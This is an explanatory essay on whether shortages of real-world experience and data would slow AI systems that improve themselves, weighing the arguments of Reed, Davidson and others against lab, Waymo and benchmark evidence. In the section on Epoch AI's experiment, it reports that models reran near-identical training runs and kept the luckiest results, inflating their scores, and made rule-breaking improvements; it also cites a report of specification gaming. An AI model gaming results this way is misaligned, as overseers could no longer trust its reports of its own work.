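In an automated laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out, which shortens both the thinking and the handling. In 2025, Huimin Zhao's group at the University of Illinois reported one that improves enzymes. It completed four rounds in four weeks, building and testing fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme. One enzyme became about 16 times as active in a chosen reaction, and another 26 times as active at neutral pH. If a person had needed two days to plan before each week-long round, instant planning would have made the project about 1.3 times as fast.

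In the same year, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University shortened the wait for data. Automated chemistry laboratories usually mixed the ingredients, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish and recorded one result. The group's system keeps the chemicals flowing, changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half-second. It collected at least ten times as much data as the older method in the same time.

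In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%. The model took three rounds over two months to beat the best earlier result, or nearly three weeks per round. These reactions usually finish within about a day, so most of each round went to something other than the reactions, and better logistics could make the rounds much shorter.

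All three laboratories worked on processes that take between seconds and days. Robots could look after more mice in a three-year experiment on lifespan, but the experiment would still take three years.

### The case of self-driving cars

A driver finds out within seconds whether a turn went well, but learning how often a driver kills someone takes a very long time. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. If a self-driving car has the same death rate λ per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/λ, or 275 million miles.

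Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Google's self-driving cars covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

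Google's project became the company Waymo, which gathered experience faster by building a larger fleet. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver. The total passed 220 million by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and reached 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Waymo's safety page. At that rate, the fleet covers as many miles in less than three days as Google's test cars drove in six years. Waymo also used simulation, and by 2021 it had driven more than 20 billion simulated miles, about a thousand times its real mileage.

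Even 271 million miles are too few to judge the death rate, since human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo therefore reports more common outcomes. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It counts deaths together with serious injuries because a car that seldom injured people but often killed them would otherwise look safe. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

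The evidence also arrives late. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) reports on an independent 2026 study of crashes between 2021 and 2024. By the time it came out, Waymo had changed its cars and software many times. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, makes the same point about Waymo's own figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo could analyse each version separately, but each would have too few miles for a firm conclusion.

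In November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, but only on ordinary streets. Sataua reports that Waymo had introduced freeway trips for passengers in California a year earlier. The company paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, then changed the software and gradually brought the trips back from late July. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of freeway near San Francisco. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways six days later, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

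It took more than three months of driving to discover that the correction was incomplete. Faster computers could have produced the correction sooner, but could have revealed the remaining fault only if the simulator included a similar closure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other unusual situations that caused trouble, including flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut.

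When a driverless car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote worker, but it has to wait for an answer. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins explains that this delay matters more on a freeway. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 31 metres every second it waits. A car that could work out the answer itself would avoid the wait, so more computing speed would help here.

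Other delays have little to do with learning. Waymo had hoped to open a full service in London by September 2026. According to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, the company still lacked a permit and the city's transport authority had not issued guidelines, so the service is unlikely to start before 2027. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames slow adoption partly on people's belief that they drive better than average. Reimer expects the public to demand cars that are many times safer than human drivers, which would require still more evidence.

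So the London delay came mostly from waiting for permission, and the freeway delay mostly from learning about rare events. The 17 years since Google began working on self-driving cars are harder to divide between these two causes. Experience came slowly partly because the fleet was small, and the fleet stayed small partly because the cars weren't yet safe enough to run without a person at the wheel. But more than 99% of Waymo's driverless miles came after its first million, when its cars were already carrying passengers. By then they had learned the basic skill from simulation and tens of millions of miles with a person at the wheel. The later miles mainly exposed rare mistakes and helped measure how safe the cars were.

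## Would the supply of experience slow an AI that improves itself?

Google and Waymo spent 17 years teaching a machine to drive. An AI that did AI research could improve the learning method itself, which might reduce the experience that every later skill requires. When each generation of AI builds a better successor, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. Unlike the speed explosion, it can also lower *n*, the number of trials a task takes. But it can't lower *n* below the minimum, *n*<sub>min</sub>, and the AI still has to obtain the remaining trials. Forecasters disagree about whether waiting for them would delay such an AI by months, years or decades.

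### Thirty years of lessons

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who came up with the soufflé cook, argued in 2023 that it could be decades. The argument was part of their estimate of the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less.

1. People learn almost every important skill by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.
2. For complex jobs this takes 20 to 30 years, because later lessons build on earlier ones.
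3. No other way of learning such jobs is known to work, so a machine that learned as well as a person would need about as long.
4. Faster computers don't help, because the world sets the pace of the lessons.

If engineers built such a learner just before 2043, it would therefore not be ready to work as a chemist or lawyer until around 2073. To illustrate the first step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine a child who spends all of childhood strapped to a chair, watching films and listening to sounds. They doubt that any choice of films would let the child stand up, walk away and go to college.

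Even on this argument, developers would have to go through the thirty years only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI with a high school education could be copied, and each copy could then study a different subject. They also argue that learning can't get much quicker, since evolution strongly favoured humans who grew up sooner and childhood is still very long. But childhood may be long partly because a child's brain has to share energy with a growing body, which a computer doesn't have to do. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found in 2014 that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most energy.

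Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named three possible ways to avoid the thirty years. Developers could simulate the jobs, record people's work on a huge scale and train on the recordings, or let many copies practise in the real world and update one shared model. They gave a 40% chance that something like this would work in time, and thought that might be too high. They multiplied ten probabilities, including this one, to get a 0.4% chance of success by 2043. If fast learning were certain, the result would still be only 1%. The largest obstacle in their estimate was the cost of computing.

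### What has happened to their examples

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used walking, driving, radiology and the simulation of a worm to show how slowly machines acquired even simple skills. Much of this is now out of date. They wrote in 2023 that robots controlled by neural networks still tripped on flat floors. Engineers have since trained a humanoid's walking policy in 15 minutes, using thousands of simulated copies of the robot. The worm has only 302 neurons, but a decade of work had not by then produced a simulated one that could crawl. In 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published one that wriggled towards food.

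They also wrote that Waymo had worked on driving for 14 years without reaching human level. Its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the example still shows that learning from real traffic can take many years.

Radiology has held up better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Slow learning is only part of the explanation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote a developer of radiology software who also blames regulation, hospitals that don't share their data, and the part of the job spent talking to other doctors.

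Language models are a more serious problem for the argument because they weaken its third step. Much like the child in the chair, they learn first from recorded material and practise only afterwards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. None of these agents had twenty years of lessons in real time. Training on recordings, the second way out that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed, has therefore worked well for some office jobs. It has not yet produced the machine their forecast required, one that can do nearly all work.

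### Experience that can run fast

Steven Byrnes considered the same objection in his 2021 estimate for a brain-like AI. In the worst case he described, the AI has to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a robot and talking to people, and copies can't share what they learn. Even an infinitely fast computer wouldn't shorten that time. Ten thousand hours would take about fourteen months without a pause.

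Byrnes thought this case very unlikely. He expected programmers to train the AI on videos, books, virtual worlds and other sources that can run at high speed, and to add comparatively little experience of the physical world at the end. His reason was that the reverse works for people, who learn to get around in virtual reality very quickly after a lifetime in the real world.

He also estimated how fast the training could run. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, trained for 14 days and used about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The lifetime anchor is ten times as large, so the same hardware could complete its thirty subjective years in 140 days, roughly 80 times as fast as real time. If 1% of the experience had to be live, those 0.3 years would add nearly four months, bringing the total to about eight months. If 10% had to be live, the total would be more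 than three years.

The estimate therefore depends on Byrnes being right that the live part is small. People who put on a virtual-reality headset are weak evidence for this, because designers make virtual worlds resemble the real one in the ways that matter to people. The real world may contain much that no designer included. But the example of the child in the chair does not count against virtual worlds, because a learner can act in them and see the results.

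### Work that nobody has written down

Books and videos can replace live experience only if they contain what the learner needs. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most work they don't. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doesn't think this would quickly produce an AI that could also cure Alzheimer's disease, design better military drones or run a large company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Reed expects that an AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would get better at passing tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

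His argument has five steps.

1. Nearly every skill takes practice.
2. For most skills, AI companies have nothing suitable for their models to practise on.
3. A more sample-efficient learner wouldn't solve this, because most of the missing data have never existed.
4. Simulations wouldn't solve it either, and nor would synthetic data, meaning data that a model generates.
5. Models will therefore get the data only by doing real work throughout the economy.

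Reed supports the first step by pointing out how uneven AI's abilities are. His example is models that could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but couldn't practise law, and still lost at tic-tac-toe. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single weakness in a leading model. Reed reasons that this much separate work wouldn't be necessary if practice in one environment improved everything else.

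For the second step, Reed asks how well AI could program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to work tens of billions of hours to supply the missing examples. Ten billion hours is about five million working years. He thinks most other jobs lack such examples today. The many books about negotiation contain advice and commentary, not a record of each move and its result. Training a model on them is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed also makes a partial exception for some legal, marketing and communications work.

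The third step is correct as arithmetic, since a learner with no relevant data learns nothing, however efficient it is. But it shows only that the learner needs some real experience. A person starting a new job has no experience of that employer either, and usually learns what matters within weeks or months. If an AI could do the same, the missing data would cause only a short delay. Reed's conclusion requires that a large amount of data is missing, or that the missing data is slow to collect.

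### Why practice may be hard to simulate

Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. One is that an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. This happens even in programming. SWE-bench tests how well models repair software, and he reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. It would be much harder to write a reliable test of whether a model could run a restaurant or win an election.

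The other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose when offered it, and nobody knows this in advance, including the people themselves. A simulator can't contain these choices because they haven't happened yet. The simulated glue had a version of this problem, because it could show only the properties of real glue that the programmer had put in. Reed compares the problem to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within minutes.

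Experiments with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, partly support him. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA to play a version without messages, entirely by playing against itself. One copy of DORA did poorly against six copies of an agent that had learned from human games, and one copy of that agent did even worse against six copies of DORA. Each had learned to cooperate in ways that didn't suit the other, and more practice against itself couldn't have taught DORA how people play.

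But the researchers solved the problem the following year without years of live games. They built a model of human play from recorded games and kept a new agent, Diplodocus, close to that model during practice. Diplodocus came first in a tournament with 62 people. Recordings were enough because people had already played tens of thousands of games under the same rules. Recordings would help less with a product that nobody has offered before.

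Reed writes that the problems an AI needs can come only from interaction with the world "in serial time". His examples are a good argument for interaction, but they don't show that it has to be serial. Many customers can respond to many copies of an AI on the same day, as users of Cursor's programming model do. The time this takes would be hard to shorten only if many lessons had to wait for the results of earlier ones, and Reed doesn't estimate how many do.

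Reed answers the obvious objection that the isolated AI might not need to master every job in advance if it could invent a method for learning very quickly on the job. He doubts that it could choose between two such methods without a varied set of real problems to try them on. He notes that evolution had such a set when it produced the human learning method.

### Does a learning method transfer?

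Tom Davidson's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026) defends the view Reed rejects. Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers rapidly improve AI software while hardware hardly changes. These researchers would develop a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's, so the AI would learn ordinary jobs from about as much data as people need, or less.

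The most important step in Davidson's argument is to distinguish a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, also work for images, sound and robots, though engineers designed them for text. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it to study string theory. Davidson therefore thinks Reed's sort of evidence, that trained models generalise poorly, doesn't count against a method that generalises well.

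The distinction is sound, but the examples are less conclusive than they seem. People remember the methods that transferred and forget the many that didn't. AlphaZero's method works for chess and Go because both have exact rules, a clear winner and trials that take almost no resources, but it hasn't made learning to drive similarly quick. The Transformer did transfer to robots, but it still needed robot training data. Even among Atari games, the best number of training updates per step varies from game to game.

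Davidson replies that developers can choose a method by testing for transfer. They would develop it on one group of digital tasks, try it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game, and keep what works. They would also include a few real-world tasks. Human learning works for mathematics even though evolution never tested whether it would. Reed would reply that a method can still exploit these digital tasks without being good at real work. They therefore disagree about whether a small sample of real tasks is enough to catch such failures. For comparison, a few real flights were enough to correct the racing drone's simulator, while one remaining fault in self-driving cars took over three months of ordinary use to appear.

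Davidson lists several ways to make learning more efficient. Models could get better at learning from the text in their context, generate practice material from a little real data, or use a new kind of algorithm. He regards people as proof that high sample efficiency is possible. But he admits it's unclear how much the efficiency of training language models from scratch has improved so far, and Reed questions this too.

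### A thousand workers for four months

For the last stage, learning ordinary jobs, Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. He writes that AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months.

The arithmetic is right, and slightly cautious. A thousand people working for a third of a year do 333 years of work, which at 2,000 hours a year gives about 667,000 hours of recordings. A learner that watched at a thousand times normal speed would finish them in four weeks. The American government's list of occupations has 867 entries, so recording a thousand people in each would take about 870,000 people, or roughly half a percent of the country's workers.

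If an apprentice needs three years to learn a job, the recordings contain about 111 times that much experience. If watching is as good as doing, the learning method could be far less efficient than a person and still have enough experience to learn from. Recordings of a thousand ordinary workers also show many mistakes and how people recover from them, which a master's demonstrations mostly lack. They still wouldn't show what happens after mistakes that only a machine would make.

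Each recording is also short, however many years they add up to. If a decision takes two years to succeed or fail, no four-month recording contains both the decision and its result. Some workers would be starting such a project and others finishing one, but these would be different projects. So the method suits a job like answering customers' questions much better than one like choosing which drugs to develop. Davidson says that skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to follow the one person who has them, as an apprentice does.

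Transformer interviewed both Reed and Davidson before Davidson's essay appeared, the closest they have come to a direct exchange. Reed considered an even more ambitious plan, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, explains the work aloud and helps whenever the AI has a problem. He thought developers would need months of this data before they could begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expected such delays to add several years. Davidson relied on economic incentives and told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way."

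Much of the difference depends on how many rounds are needed. Suppose each round takes four months of recording and four months of training, testing and planning the next. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion, which leaves time for only one and a half rounds. Five rounds would take more than three years. Faster thinking could shorten the training, testing and planning but not the recording, so five rounds would still take at least twenty months unless the recordings overlapped.

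Companies may also refuse to share their data. Many see it as their main advantage over competitors, and AI companies now win customers by promising never to train on it. Davidson suggests that an AI company could pay a business more for its data than the business could earn by keeping it private, or could train a model that only that business may use. He accepts that managers might hold out for more money, that employees might resist being replaced, and that learning would be slower if each company's data stayed separate.

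### Delays that Davidson accepts

Davidson does expect a shortage of data to slow the software intelligence explosion itself, for two reasons.

He calls one of them the paradigm tax. Today's models understand current methods because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and a few papers by the inventor won't be enough because models need many more examples than a person does. Models that had reached human level at AI research could therefore fall below it when they start using their own inventions. They could write the missing material themselves, but this takes computing power, and material written by a model often teaches less than material written by people.

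The other delay comes when models become better than the experts they learn from. Until then, developers can improve their data by paying people with more expertise. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to show its models how to build financial models. Once an AI surpasses the best people, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for a long time or by inventing problems whose answers it can check.

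Davidson argues that these delays don't stop progress from accelerating, because they lengthen every step by about the same proportion. The table illustrates this with an invented example in which each step would take half as long as the one before if there were no delays. The last column adds a fixed wait instead of a proportional delay.

| Step | Months with no delay | Months if every step takes 50% longer | Months if every step includes a two-month wait |
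|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.02 |
| All ten | 24 | 36 | 44 |

With a proportional delay, the steps still shrink towards nothing, as Davidson says, but with a fixed delay they never get shorter than two months. His conclusion therefore holds only if experience speeds up along with everything else. That is plausible for checking a mathematical proof, but not for waiting to see how customers react. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

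Davidson also argues that this explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. But a researcher who tries a new training method has to wait while a computer trains a network with it. Faster thinking doesn't speed up that computer, just as it doesn't make a soufflé bake faster.

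Davidson counts this as a shortage of computing, not data, and concedes that it could prevent an explosion. He measures the strength of the feedback by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Some improvements work well only in larger training runs, and he says that *r* might be half as large if training runs couldn't grow. In 2025, he and Tom Houlden used a middle estimate of about 1.2, which would fall to about 0.6 if halved. Naam is more pessimistic, estimating in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself.

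### Can AI invent better ways to learn?

Davidson's plan depends on automated researchers inventing better learning methods, and Epoch AI has tested this directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. SDPO was a good target because Davidson names this kind of self-teaching as a promising route to sample efficiency. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access.

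Claude Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods, and its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules, only 15% of the gain remained. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, although they had noted that this would inflate the scores. An automated researcher that fools itself or its employers in this way would need a person to check its work, which would slow the whole process to human speed.

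Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. The idea was therefore hard to carry out as well as to come up with. But this test covered only one invention, and failing to rediscover it within a fixed budget doesn't show that models can't invent other methods.

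Models do better when they have a clear score to improve. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By April 2026, contestants had credited AI agents with four of the recent records. METR warns that the models may have learned ideas for the task from their training data. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 also beat the fastest known method for training an image classifier on one graphics processor, while two other leading models couldn't.

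A test by the AI company Prime Intellect comes closer to measuring sample efficiency. It counts how many training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed standard. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the best human method took 2,600. In just under nine days, Fable 5 found a method that took 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. If every step uses the same amount of text, that method needed 17% less text than the starting one. None of the models tested produced a fundamentally new method. The winning entries combined techniques similar to ones researchers had already published. People need thousands of times less text than language models do, so improvements of this size would have to accumulate for a long time to reach human efficiency.

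Models do even worse when a research question has no score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that spent six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They also didn't make good use of the thinking time available, giving up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finishing with more than half of one budget unspent.

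This supports Reed's claim that AI research includes skills that models can't easily practise. He told Transformer that an automated researcher would probably be worst at inventing new paradigms. Davidson partly agrees. He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and that developers may have to record their own researchers at work. But he points out that AI companies have an advantage here, because the real work takes place on their own computers and they can see exactly where a model goes wrong.

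### Faster progress on measurable work

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. It found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR's best guess, reported in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

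The Indian Express also reports that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, a process becomes 1.9 times as fast if 52% of it speeds up twelvefold and the rest stays the same. This calculation is only an illustration, because the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the models improved during the year. But it fits a process that spends much of its time on steps that faster work doesn't shorten, such as training runs.

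METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz.

The finding doesn't show whether Reed or Davidson is right, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, where both expect AI to improve quickly because it can easily get practice. They disagree about work that is hard to score. Reed expects progress there to depend on how widely companies use AI, while Davidson expects it to follow soon after progress in research.

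Results from such work are mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. On tasks from its own researchers' work, OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. The low success rate at writing software fits poorly with a simple version of Reed's argument, because programming is the work models have practiced most.

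Robots provide some evidence for Davidson's view. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. In a video, the robots solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. The model also beat most systems built specifically for robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Reed wrote in May that he had seen no convincing evidence of such broad transfer, and these results are at least a partial example. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic showed how much related practice the model had already had and how often the robots failed.
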